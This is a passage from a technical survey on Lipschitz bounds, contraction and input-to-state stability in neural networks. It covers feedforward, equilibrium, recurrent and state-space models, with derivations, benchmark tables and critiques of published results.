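Adding the slope constraints and completing the square shows that ΔᵢᵀMᵢΔᵢ ≤ Δᵢ₋₁ᵀMᵢ₋₁Δᵢ₋₁. Like a storage function with no supply, ΔᵀMΔ therefore never increases from layer to layer. Its initial value is the squared distance between the inputs, so comparing its final value with the squared distance between the outputs gives L.

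With the best multipliers, the recursion gives exactly the LipSDP-Neuron bound. But finding them would require solving for all layers together, so Xu and Sivaranjani choose multipliers one layer at a time. Their main algorithm, ECLipsE, does this by solving a small semidefinite programme that takes the next weight matrix into account. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the programme with a formula that does not use the next weight matrix. It sets each layer's single multiplier to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.

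For the two-unit example, ECLipsE gives L = 1 (as a limit, since it requires strict inequalities) and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 ≈ 1.41. ECLipsE-Fast does not account for the cancellation in the second weight matrix because it computes its multiplier without that matrix.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on a laptop, using randomly generated ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. The table shows each bound as a fraction of the product of layer norms, followed by the computing time. A method that ran out of time on a smaller network counts as too slow for larger ones.

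| Layers × units per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 0.765, 303 s | 0.765, 28 s | 0.878, 125 s | 0.881, 0.05 s |
| 50 × 80 | over 15 min | 0.670, 82 s | over 15 min | 0.823, 0.09 s |
| 100 × 80 | over 15 min | 0.557, 157 s | over 15 min | 0.751, 0.14 s |
| 50 × 1,000 | over 30 min | over 30 min | over 30 min | 0.912, 15.6 s |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer loses almost no accuracy where a comparison is possible. For n layers of m units, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Width therefore still limits ECLipsE, which did not finish within 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 units.

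The improvement over the product of norms is modest. Even the ratio of 0.557 for 100 layers is an average reduction of only 0.6% per layer, and the advantage shrinks as the layers get wider. The true Lipschitz constants of these networks are unknown, so all of the bounds may still be far too high. Results for random weights are also weak evidence about trained networks. On networks trained on MNIST with three layers and 100 to 400 units, LipSDP and ECLipsE gave very similar bounds, so the fast version was the sensible choice.

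The results for two older methods in the same tests should be read with caution. LipDiff, which replaces the semidefinite programme with eigenvalue optimisation, returned bounds up to 2.6 million times the product of norms. Every CPLip bound is almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer bound, which suggests that CPLip appeared to be the most accurate method on small networks because of a missing factor of 2.

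According to a review in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), later variants often produce tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. The paper uses these bounds to test the stability of feedback loops containing deep networks, so the method is again applied in the small-gain setting.

### From analysis to training

A bound can make a network more robust only if it influences training, because computing a tighter bound on a finished network does not change the network. Fazlyab and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the LipSDP bound of MNIST networks, but this training did not hold the bound to a chosen value.

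Pauli and colleagues put the matrix inequality into the training itself. The term W₁ᵀW₁ is an obstacle because it is quadratic in the weights. Using the Schur complement in the opposite direction, to add a block instead of eliminating one, removes it:

[L²I, −W₀ᵀΛ, 0; −ΛW₀, 2Λ, −W₁ᵀ; 0, −W₁, I] ⪰ 0.

For fixed Λ, this is linear in L² and in all the weights. Their algorithm trains one copy of the weights on the data, adjusts a second copy to satisfy the inequality, and pulls the two together. The second copy satisfies the chosen bound throughout training, but every round requires a semidefinite programme, and fixing Λ in advance makes the bound looser than necessary. Wang and Manchester (2023) point out in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that such methods become very slow at around 1,000 units.

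### SDP-based Lipschitz layers

A formula that satisfies the inequality for every choice of free weights would avoid these costs, since ordinary gradient training could then adjust the free weights without any constraint. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived such formulas from a single condition. They consider layers of the form

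x_next = Hx + Gσ(Wx + b).

Adding the slope constraints as before shows that the layer is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal Λ with no negative entries satisfies

[I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WᵀΛ; −GᵀH − ΛW, 2Λ − GᵀG] ⪰ 0.

For a residual layer, H = I, so the top-left block is zero. A matrix with no negative eigenvalues can have a zero block on its diagonal only if the rest of those rows is zero too. This forces G = −WᵀΛ, which explains why the convex potential layer uses the same matrix on both sides of the activation. The remaining condition is 2Λ − ΛWWᵀΛ ⪰ 0. Writing T = 2Λ⁻¹ turns it into T ⪰ WWᵀ, meaning that T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, and the layer becomes

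x_next = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b).

The simplest choice is T = ‖W‖²I, which gives exactly the convex potential layer. The same condition also makes the linear layer T^(−½)Wx + b 1-Lipschitz, so each choice of T produces two layers:

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I | Spectral normalisation (division by the norm) | Convex potential layer |
| I, for W with orthonormal rows | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wᵀσ(Wx + b) |
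| Diagonal of row sums of \|WWᵀ\| | Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SDP-based Lipschitz layer with equal scales |

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) generalises the last row by giving each unit a trainable scale qᵢ > 0:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ|·qⱼ/qᵢ.

This T is large enough. For any vector z, 2|zᵢzⱼ| ≤ (qⱼ/qᵢ)zᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)zⱼ². Multiplying by |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ| and adding over all pairs gives zᵀWWᵀz ≤ zᵀTz.

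For the earlier example W = [1, 1; 0, 1], WWᵀ = [2, 1; 1, 1] and ‖W‖² = 2.618. Equal scales give T = diag(3, 2), so the two units have step sizes 2/3 and 1. The convex potential layer uses a step size of 0.764 for both units. With q = (1.618, 1), both diagonal entries of T equal 2.618 and the two layers coincide.

For some W, no choice of q makes them coincide. If WWᵀ has ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, then ‖W‖² = 1.5, but the SLL formula gives a T with at least one entry of 2 or more for every q. This happens because taking absolute values discards the cancellation between positive and negative terms. The general condition T ⪰ WWᵀ covers the convex potential layer for every W, while the SLL formula covers it only for some.

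In return, the formula guarantees that T is large enough, apart from rounding, without using the power method. Avoiding the power method also makes the layer faster to train. Araujo and colleagues report 105 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for their largest network, compared with 163 for a convex potential network with the same 236 million parameters. Their network also certified more images, in results they corrected after finding an implementation error. However, they used a different training loss, so the new layer may not account for all of the gain.

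The derivation requires activations that act on each unit separately and have slopes between 0 and 1. The residual layers therefore cannot use GroupSort, an activation that sorts features within groups and is popular in 1-Lipschitz networks. The linear layers in the table do not have this restriction.

### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester chose H = 0 instead, which gives a layer without a skip connection, x_next = Gσ(Wx + b). Eliminating the input difference with the Schur complement leaves

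2Λ ⪰ GᵀG + ΛWWᵀΛ.

To satisfy this, take any two matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and any diagonal matrix Ψ with positive entries. Then set

G = √2·AᵀΨ,  W = √2·Ψ⁻¹B,  Λ = Ψ².

The right-hand side becomes 2Ψ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψ = 2Ψ², which equals the left-hand side. Wang and Manchester call this a sandwich layer because the activation is between two weight matrices that share a constraint.

The two-unit example has this form, with Aᵀ = [1, −1]/√2, B = [1; 1]/√2 and Ψ = I. Limiting each weight matrix separately to norm 1 would require dividing both by √2, which would produce f/2 even though f is already 1-Lipschitz. In a classifier, this would halve the margin and therefore the certified radius.

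The condition AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I means that the rows of [A, B] are orthonormal. Wang and Manchester obtain such matrices from free matrices X and Y through a version of the Cayley transform:

Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY,  Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z),  Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

If Y = 0, then Z is skew-symmetric and A is orthogonal, as in the Cayley layers described earlier. I + Z is always invertible, because its symmetric part is I + YᵀY, whose eigenvalues are all at least 1.

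When several sandwich layers follow one another, the last matrix of one layer merges with the first matrix of the next. The result is an ordinary feedforward network with hidden weight matrices

W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹B_kA_(k−1)ᵀΨ_(k−1).

With Ψ = I, such a matrix can have a norm of up to 2, so the product of the layer norms can be well above 1 while the network remains 1-Lipschitz.

Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given L if and only if its weights have this form, up to a scaling of the first and last layers. Training can thus reach every network that LipSDP-Neuron would certify, without solving a semidefinite programme. Stacking SDP-based Lipschitz layers gives no such guarantee for residual networks, because each layer must satisfy the condition separately. Even for a single residual layer, the formula misses some layers that satisfy the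 matrix inequality once L exceeds 1, because the inequality's top-left block is then no longer zero and G does not have to equal −WᵀΛ. Wang and Manchester give a layer with a bound of 1.001 that no rescaling of an SDP-based layer can produce.

A disadvantage of sandwich layers is that training has to recompute a matrix inverse whenever the weights change. For circular convolutions, the Fourier method used for Cayley layers also works here. On images of 32 × 32 pixels, it requires 544 small inverses per layer, because the symmetry of real-valued signals makes almost half of the 1,024 frequencies redundant.

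Control engineers have begun to use layers with a prescribed Lipschitz bound as components. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds a network F with a chosen bound γ and subtracts the constant F(0). The subtraction makes the output zero at the equilibrium, as a Lyapunov function requires, without changing γ.

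## Networks with feedback: equilibrium, recurrent and state-space models

A feedforward classifier receives its input once, so an attacker can disturb it only once, and the network is safe if no layer increases distances. In a network with feedback, the same weights act many times and input arrives at every step. Take a single state with the update

x_(t+1) = ρx_t + u_t.

If each update multiplies the distance between two states by at most ρ < 1, an attacker who changes every input by ε can shift the state by up to ε/(1 − ρ), which is 10ε for ρ = 0.9 and 100ε for ρ = 0.99. With ρ = 1, the shift can grow by ε at every step without limit. Networks with feedback therefore need strict contraction (ρ < 1) to guarantee a bounded shift, but contraction also makes the effect of earlier inputs fade over time.

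### NAIS-Net

Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-NET*, dealt with forgetting by supplying the input again at every layer. A block of their network starts from x(0) = 0 and repeats

x(k+1) = x(k) + hσ(Ax(k) + Bu + b),

where u is the block's input and A, B and b are the same at every step. Without the term Bu, a stable block would send all inputs to the same state. With it, each input has its own equilibrium.

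Their stability condition requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian I + hDA to have absolute value below 1, where D holds the slopes of σ. Since D changes from step to step, this condition alone does not exclude growth, for the same reason as in the switching example. But the weights that they actually use satisfy a stronger condition. In fully connected blocks they set

A = −RᵀR − εI,

with a small ε > 0, and rescale R during training so that the eigenvalues of −A stay between ε and 1 − ε. Let P = −A, and measure differences v between states by √(vᵀPv). In this distance, the Jacobian has the same norm as the symmetric matrix I − hP^½DP^½, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 for h ≤ 1. The same P works for all slopes, so switching the slopes cannot cause growth. The price is that A is symmetric and the block cannot rotate its state. For convolutions, they fix the centre of each filter near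 −1 and limit the other entries, which makes the Jacobian contract in the maximum norm.

With tanh, a block can rest only where the argument of σ is zero, so its only equilibrium is x̄ = −A⁻¹(Bu + b). The paper prints this formula without the minus sign and the bias. A tanh block that runs to convergence therefore computes only a linear function of its input plus a constant, and Ciccone and colleagues point out that it has to stop early. ReLU is zero for all negative arguments, so a ReLU block can have a whole region of equilibria. With one unit, A = −1, B = 1, b = 0 and u = 1, a state that starts at 0 converges to 1, but a state that starts at 3 stays there. These equilibria are Lyapunov stable. They are not asymptotically stable, although the paper claims they are, because a state that starts at 3.1 never returns to 3.

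For tanh, the paper bounds the effect of an input perturbation w on the state by h‖B‖·‖w‖/(1 − ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the contraction factor per step. As the units saturate, ρ̄ approaches 1, so the bound can be very loose. If A has an eigenvalue of −0.01, the equilibrium moves by up to 100 times the change in Bu. Allowing tanh slopes as small as 0.1 raises the bound to 1,000 times.

The main experiments measured accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, a 30-step block scored 97.28%, compared with 96.69% for the best ResNet variant. A stable variant without the repeated input failed to learn. Ciccone and colleagues also report a 33% smaller generalisation gap, which is the difference between accuracy on training and test images. In the accuracy figures, the reduction appears only on CIFAR-100:

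| Data | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 99.86% | 91.72% | 8.14 points |
| CIFAR-10 | NAIS-Net, 10 steps per block | 99.50% | 91.25% | 8.25 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 97.42% | 66.34% | 31.08 points |
| CIFAR-100 | NAIS-Net, 10 steps per block | 86.91% | 66.07% | 20.84 points |

The gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-100 shrank because NAIS-Net fitted the training images less well, and it did not classify new images better. The more useful result is that a network with 540 processing steps trained without difficulty.

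### Monotone equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network skips the intermediate steps and solves directly for a state that satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b).

With arbitrary weights, the equilibrium equation may have no solution or several. In *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, Winston and Kolter (2020) guarantee exactly one solution by requiring I − W ⪰ mI for some m > 0, which means that all eigenvalues of the symmetric part of I − W are at least m.

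The slope inequality used in LipSDP shows why this works. Let z and z′ be equilibria for the inputs x and x′, and write v = z − z′ and d = x − x′. The arguments of σ differ by Wv + Ud. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, then

vᵀ(Wv + Ud − v) ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives vᵀ(I − W)v ≤ vᵀUd. The left-hand side is at least m‖v‖² and the right-hand side is at most ‖v‖·‖U‖·‖d‖, so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)·‖x − x′‖.

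When x = x′, the right-hand side is zero, so each input has at most one equilibrium. The equilibrium is a Lipschitz function of the input with constant ‖U‖/m, and multiplying this constant by the norm of the output layer gives a Lipschitz constant for the class scores.

To satisfy the condition for all values of the free matrices A and B, Winston and Kolter set

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

The symmetric part of I − W is then mI + AᵀA. It does not depend on the skew-symmetric part B − Bᵀ, so training can make B − Bᵀ arbitrarily large. In the antisymmetric layer, by contrast, a large skew-symmetric matrix could produce large amplification.

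An equilibrium can exist without being easy to find. Take W = 10·[0, −1; 1, 0], which satisfies the condition with m = 1, and let Ux + b = (101, 0) with ReLU. The only equilibrium is (1, 10). But repeatedly applying the layer from (0, 0) gives (101, 0), (101, 1010), (0, 1010) and then (0, 0) again, so the iteration cycles for ever. A damped version,

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

multiplies the error by at most √(1 − 2αm + α²L²), where L = ‖I − W‖. This is the same factor as for a forward Euler step, and it is below 1 if α < 2m/L². In the example, the best α guarantees a factor of only 0.995, so reducing the error tenfold can take about 460 iterations. Winston and Kolter prefer Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which alternates the activation with multiplication by (I + α(I − W))⁻¹ and converges for every α > 0. With a suitable α it guarantees a factor of 0.905 here, or about 23 iterations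 for a tenfold reduction.

The choice of solver also affected training. Winston and Kolter trained ordinary equilibrium networks with Broyden's method, a general-purpose equation solver. All the networks diverged within a few passes through the data, including those whose W had the monotone form.

Training with splitting methods was stable. On CIFAR-10, a monotone network with 172,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for a neural ODE and 58.9% for an augmented neural ODE, which has extra state components. The monotone network trained in 1.4 hours, the neural ODE in 4.4 and the augmented neural ODE in 3.3. A larger network with about a million parameters, trained on augmented images, reached 89.0%.

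None of this limits the Lipschitz constant to a chosen value. Winston and Kolter leave U unconstrained because, for a fixed input, Ux acts only as a bias and does not affect whether an equilibrium exists. But if training makes ‖U‖ equal to 50 with m = 1, the bound allows the equilibrium to move 50 times as far as the input. Unlike a product of layer norms, the bound does not deteriorate with depth. In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) used Lipschitz bounds for these networks to derive depth-independent bounds on generalisation error.

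The constant m is also a margin for errors in the weights. If rounding changes W by a matrix of norm e < m, the condition still holds with m − e in place of m, so the equilibrium remains unique. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes the parametrisation as a way to build this margin into the network during training.

### Weighted and non-Euclidean versions

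The monotone condition rejects some networks that are well behaved. Suppose one unit feeds another with weight 10 and there is no feedback, so W = [0, 10; 0, 0]. The equilibrium exists and is unique, because we can compute the second unit and then the first. But the symmetric part of I − W has an eigenvalue of −4, so the condition rejects the network. It would accept the connection only if the weight were below 2.

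*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) enlarges the set of networks by using a weighted inner product. In terms of the slope inequalities, each unit gets its own multiplier λᵢ > 0. With the multipliers on the diagonal of Λ, a unique equilibrium requires only that Λ(I − W) + (I − W)ᵀΛ have positive eigenvalues. Multipliers of 1 and 26 are enough for the example. For an output y = Vz, the stronger condition

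Λ(I − W) + (I − W)ᵀΛ − (1/γ)(VᵀV + ΛUUᵀΛ) ⪰ 0

guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. To see this, multiply by v on both sides and use 2vᵀΛUd ≤ ‖UᵀΛv‖²/γ + γ‖d‖². What remains is ‖Vv‖² ≤ γ²‖d‖².

A feedforward network is an equilibrium network whose W contains only connections from earlier layers to later ones, so this condition covers feedforward networks too. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo et al., 2023) shows that Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks include as special cases convex potential layers, SDP-based Lipschitz layers, almost-orthogonal layers, sandwich layers and monotone equilibrium networks.

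*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* instead builds equilibrium networks on contraction in the maximum norm and computes the equilibrium by averaging each new state with the old one. Let μ be the logarithmic norm of W for the maximum norm, which is the largest row total when off-diagonal entries count by absolute value. If μ < 1, the equilibrium is unique, and its largest component changes by at most

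‖U‖_∞/(1 − μ)

times the largest change to any pixel, where ‖U‖_∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values in U. The proof looks only at the component of z that changes most. With a slope of at most 1, that component cannot change more than its argument does, and no other component contributes a larger change to the argument.

Neither norm is better for all networks. The matrix W = [−9.5, 10; 0, 0] satisfies the maximum-norm condition, with μ = 0.5, but fails the Euclidean one. The large rotation in the earlier example satisfies the Euclidean condition but fails the maximum-norm one, with μ = 10. The maximum-norm condition therefore restricts the skew-symmetric part of W, which the Euclidean condition leaves free.

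A certificate can also use the biases, which these formulas omit. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) describes each ReLU unit by polynomial equations and inequalities, then uses semidefinite programmes to certify robustness and estimate Lipschitz constants.

### Recurrent networks with skew-symmetric weights

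A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, so the input differs from step to step. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, used the antisymmetric layer as such a network:

h_t = h_(t−1) + ε tanh((W − Wᵀ − γI)h_(t−1) + Vx_t + b).

They prove that without damping the Jacobian of the underlying differential equation has purely imaginary eigenvalues at every moment. To conclude that gradients neither explode nor vanish, they also assume that the Jacobian changes slowly, which they justify by noting that the slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1. But a bounded slope can still change abruptly, because it depends on the input.

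The switching example needed specially chosen biases, but in a recurrent network the inputs can play that role. With V = I and the same two-unit rotation, one input sequence holds the first unit's argument near 0 and the second's near 1.82, where tanh has slope 0.1, and then swaps the two values. Under this input, a small difference in the state grows about tenfold in roughly 100 steps of length 0.1.

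Chang and colleagues added the damping γ because forward Euler is unstable for imaginary eigenvalues. Their illustration, with eigenvalues −0.15 ± 2i and step size ε = 0.1, shows a trajectory at a constant distance from the origin. By their own criterion, this step is unstable at the origin, because |1 + 0.1·(−0.15 + 2i)| ≈ 1.005 > 1. Near the origin the state spirals outwards until the flatter parts of tanh slow the growth. *Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2019) reports that learning is extremely sensitive to ε and γ and that no rule for choosing them is known, so users have to search a fine grid.

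The network retained information well. In the hardest test, it read a CIFAR-10 image one row at a time, then 968 steps of random noise, and then had to classify the image. The comparison includes the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design whose trainable gates control what it keeps.

| Network | MNIST, pixel by pixel | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 followed by noise |
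|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.3% | 92.6% | 11.6% |
| AntisymmetricRNN | 98.0% | 95.8% | 48.3% |
| AntisymmetricRNN with a gate | 98.8% | 93.1% | 54.7% |
| The same with unrestricted weights | – | – | 46.2% |

On the two MNIST tasks, AntisymmetricRNN had about a seventh of the LSTM's parameters. The last row suggests that skew symmetry explains only a small part of the improvement on noisy CIFAR-10. Replacing the skew-symmetric weights with unrestricted ones lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, but the model still beat the LSTM by almost 35 points. Most of that lead probably comes from adding a small correction to the old state at each step. All of these tests measure memory and trainability, so they provide little evidence about robustness.

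*Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) instead puts a linear term outside the activation:

dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b).

The difference between two trajectories with the same inputs then grows at a rate of at most μ(A) + ‖W‖, where μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A. If μ(A) < −‖W‖, the network contracts for every input sequence, however quickly the slopes change. A may have any skew-symmetric part, since that part does not affect μ(A). Not all weights satisfy this condition, so a program has to enforce it or check it after training. The condition also requires the linear damping to exceed the largest possible effect of W, which shortens the network's memory.

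### Input-to-state stability

For systems with a continuing input, control engineers often use input-to-state stability (ISS). A system is ISS if

‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x_0‖, k) + γ(largest input so far),

where β shrinks to zero as k grows, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For networks with biases, the definition adds a similar term for their size. The effect of the initial state thus dies out, and bounded inputs keep the state bounded.

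Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) applies the same condition to the difference between two trajectories, with the largest difference between their inputs replacing the largest input. As with gain, robustness requires the incremental version.

The LSTM and a simpler design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), are δISS only for some weights. A GRU computes

h_next = z∘h + (1 − z)∘tanh(W_h u + U_h(r∘h) + b),

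where ∘ multiplies component by component, and the gates z and r are logistic functions of the input and the state. Let z̄ and r̄ be their largest possible values, and let U_z and U_r be the matrices through which the state affects them. For states between −1 and 1, a direct calculation in the maximum norm shows that the GRU is δISS if

‖U_h‖(r̄ + ¼‖U_r‖) + ‖U_z‖/(2(1 − z̄)) < 1.

The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of the logistic function. For a GRU to retain information for about 100 steps, z must be near 0.99. The condition then requires ‖U_z‖ < 0.02, so the update gate can hardly respond to the GRU's hidden state.

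In an LSTM, the stored cell value can reach 1/(1 − f̄), where f̄ is the largest value of the forget gate, so a small change in that gate can have a large effect. Let ō be the largest value of the output gate, and let U_f, U_i, U_o and U_g be the matrices through which the output affects the three gates and the candidate value. The network is δISS if both eigenvalues of

[f̄, α; ō·f̄, ō·α + ¼‖U_o‖],  α = ¼‖U_f‖/(1 − f̄) + ¼‖U_i‖ + ‖U_g‖,

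are below 1 in absolute value.

De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for a gated design that needs no such condition. They started from the chaos-free network (CFN), which Laurent and von Brecht introduced in 2017 after finding that LSTMs and GRUs can behave chaotically even without input. Its update is

h_next = f∘tanh(h) + i∘tanh(Wu + b),

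where f and i are gates. With bounded inputs, f never exceeds some f̄ < 1, so ‖h_next‖ ≤ f̄‖h‖ + ‖W‖·‖u‖ + ‖b‖. Repeating this inequality proves that every CFN is ISS.

Not every CFN is δISS, and one unit is enough to show it. Suppose that f is close to zero, the last tanh equals 0.995, and i is the logistic function of 10h − 5. Depending on where it starts, the state settles near 0.007 or near 0.99, although the input is the same. De Carli and colleagues prove δISS under the condition

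f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖φ̄ < 1,

where R_f and R_i carry the state to the gates and φ̄ < 1 bounds the last tanh. All their trained CFNs violated it. This does not prove that those networks were unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also strict. The bound they use for f̄ itself grows with ‖R_f‖, so ‖R_f‖ has to be below about 0.74 even if all the other weights and biases are zero.

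They solve this by setting R_f = R_i = 0. The condition becomes f̄ < 1, which always holds for bounded inputs. They call the result the decoupled-gate network (DGN) and stack several layers so that the gates of later layers can still depend on earlier states.

The DGN was tested on two standard simulations, with each model scored by a fit percentage, where 100% means a perfect prediction. On a chemical reactor, the DGN scored 95.6%, the CFN 96.1% and an LSTM trained with a stability penalty 96.5%. On a system of four water tanks, the DGN scored 92.6% and the CFN 94.0%. A stabilised GRU had scored 97.0% in earlier work, but on different data. The guarantee therefore lowered the fit by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points compared with the CFN. The networks had only seven units per layer, so the loss of accuracy on larger problems is unknown.

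### Recurrent equilibrium networks and R2DN

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, combine a linear system with an equilibrium layer:

x_next = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,  w = σ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u).

The output is a linear combination of x, w and u. At every time step the network solves the second equation for w, which it can do one unit at a time if D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal.

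The contraction proof uses a storage function V = ΔxᵀPΔx for the difference Δx between two trajectories with the same inputs. Adding the slope inequalities with multipliers Λ shows that V shrinks at least by a factor of ᾱ² per step if

[ᾱ²P, −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ] − [A, B₁]ᵀP[A, B₁] ⪰ 0.

After a change of variables, the designers set a larger version of this matrix equal to XᵀX + εI, where X is a free matrix, and read the weights off its blocks. Such a matrix always has positive eigenvalues, so every X gives a contracting network. As in the monotone equilibrium network, some skew-symmetric parts cancel and remain free. To prescribe a gain γ as well, they use the dissipation inequality

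V_next − V ≤ γ²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖²,

where Δu and Δy are the differences between the two inputs and the two outputs. This gives an incremental gain of at most γ. The norm covers the whole sequence, so an attacker who may change each of 400 inputs by ε can produce an output difference of length 20γε.

The successor design R2DN, short for robust recurrent deep network, removes the equation for w. It connects a linear system to an ordinary feedforward network g whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, for example one made of sandwich layers. If v is the signal that the linear system sends to g and w is the reply, then ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δv‖. It is therefore enough to choose the linear system so that

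V_next ≤ ᾱ²V + ‖Δw‖² − ‖Δv‖²,

which is a small-gain argument. Each time step now requires one pass through g, which graphics processors handle efficiently, and g can be deep without enlarging the matrix inequality.

With a single state, the update is x_next = ax + bg(cx), and the network contracts if |bc| < 1 − |a|. This condition limits the strength of the nonlinear feedback, |bc|, to less than 0.1 for a = 0.9 and less than 0.01 for a = 0.99. The proof therefore covers a state with a long linear memory only if its nonlinear feedback is weak.

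### State-space models

State-space models for long sequences avoid nonlinear feedback altogether. Each layer contains a linear system,

x_next = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du,

and nonlinear functions act only on its outputs, between the layers. Because A is constant, its eigenvalues do settle whether the state is stable. With a diagonal A, setting each entry to exp(−exp(ν) + iθ) keeps its absolute value below 1 for all real ν and θ, so training needs no constraint.

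But stability alone does not limit how large the gain can be. A single state with eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 has gain |bc|/(1 − λ). With b = c = 1, the gain is 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Stacking ten such layers multiplies their gains.

A prescribed gain requires a condition on all four matrices together. Suppose that the combined matrix [A, B; C, D] has norm at most 1. Then

‖x_next‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ ‖x‖² + ‖u‖²

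at every step, which is the dissipation inequality for a gain of 1 with V = ‖x‖². Multiplying the output by γ gives a gain of at most γ. According to a standard result in control theory, the bounded real lemma, every linear system with gain below 1 can take this form after a change of coordinates and the removal of redundant states, so the condition costs no expressiveness. L2RU, which Massai and Ferrari-Trecate proposed in 2025, likewise uses free parameters that guarantee a prescribed gain for each linear system. It combines these systems with Lipschitz-bounded nonlinear functions, so the gain of the whole network is bounded as well. For linear systems the incremental gain equals the ordinary gain, so the product also bounds differences between outputs.

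Selective state-space models, such as Mamba, let the input choose the coefficients:

x_next = a(u)x + b(u)u.

If a(u) is diagonal with entries between 0 and some ā < 1, the difference between two states still shrinks under any shared input sequence. The switching problem does not arise because all such matrices shrink Euclidean distance. It can return if a(u) switches between different rotations or other non-diagonal matrices as the input changes.

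A difference between the inputs, however, changes the coefficients. If a state has reached 100, reducing a from 0.99 to 0.98 for one step lowers the next state by 1, however small the change in the input that caused the reduction. The incremental gain therefore depends on how steeply a(u) varies and how large the state can become. If b(u) is proportional to u, the term b(u)u is quadratic and has no finite Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs. A certificate for a selective model thus needs limits on the inputs, the state and the coefficient functions. The DGN's gates also depend only on the layer's input, but the DGN has such limits, and tanh keeps its state between −2 and 2.

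### What contraction costs in memory

If a network contracts by a factor of ρ per step, the influence of an old input shrinks at least that fast. For the one-state system at the start of this section, the trade-off is exact:

| ρ | Largest shift when every input changes by ε | Share of an input left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100ε | 37% | 0.004% |
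| 0.999 | 1,000ε | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Retaining 1% of an input after 1,000 steps requires ρ to be at least 0.9954, and the shift can then reach about 217ε. Scaling the inputs down by a factor of 217 would limit the shift to ε, but it would also weaken each remembered input by the same factor.

Chang and colleagues saw the same conflict in AntisymmetricRNN. Over a broad range of small γ, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the last state with respect to the first stayed around 1 for up to 800 steps, but large γ made the gradients vanish. Researchers who need long memory therefore often avoid contraction. *Information propagation dynamics in Deep Graph Networks* (Gravina, 2024) uses antisymmetric weights to carry information between distant nodes of a graph because these weights dissipate little.

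A larger state can reduce the conflict. A chain of 100 states, each of which copies its predecessor at every step, has a gain of 1 and stores an input unchanged for 100 steps before discarding it. In the general contraction bound Cρᵏ, this memory requires C to be about 34,000 if ρ = 0.9. The forgetting rate limits memory severely only when C is close to 1, as it is in the one-state system. But the chain needs one state for every step of memory, and it stores all inputs equally well, whether or not they are important.

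For some tasks, engineers want the effect of a model's initial state to fade. A model of a chemical reactor, for example, usually starts with an unknown internal state, and its predictions are useful only once that state no longer affects them. In the water-tank test, excluding the first 25 steps from the score raised the DGN's fit from 92.6% to 95.5%.

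## Certified accuracy of stable image classifiers

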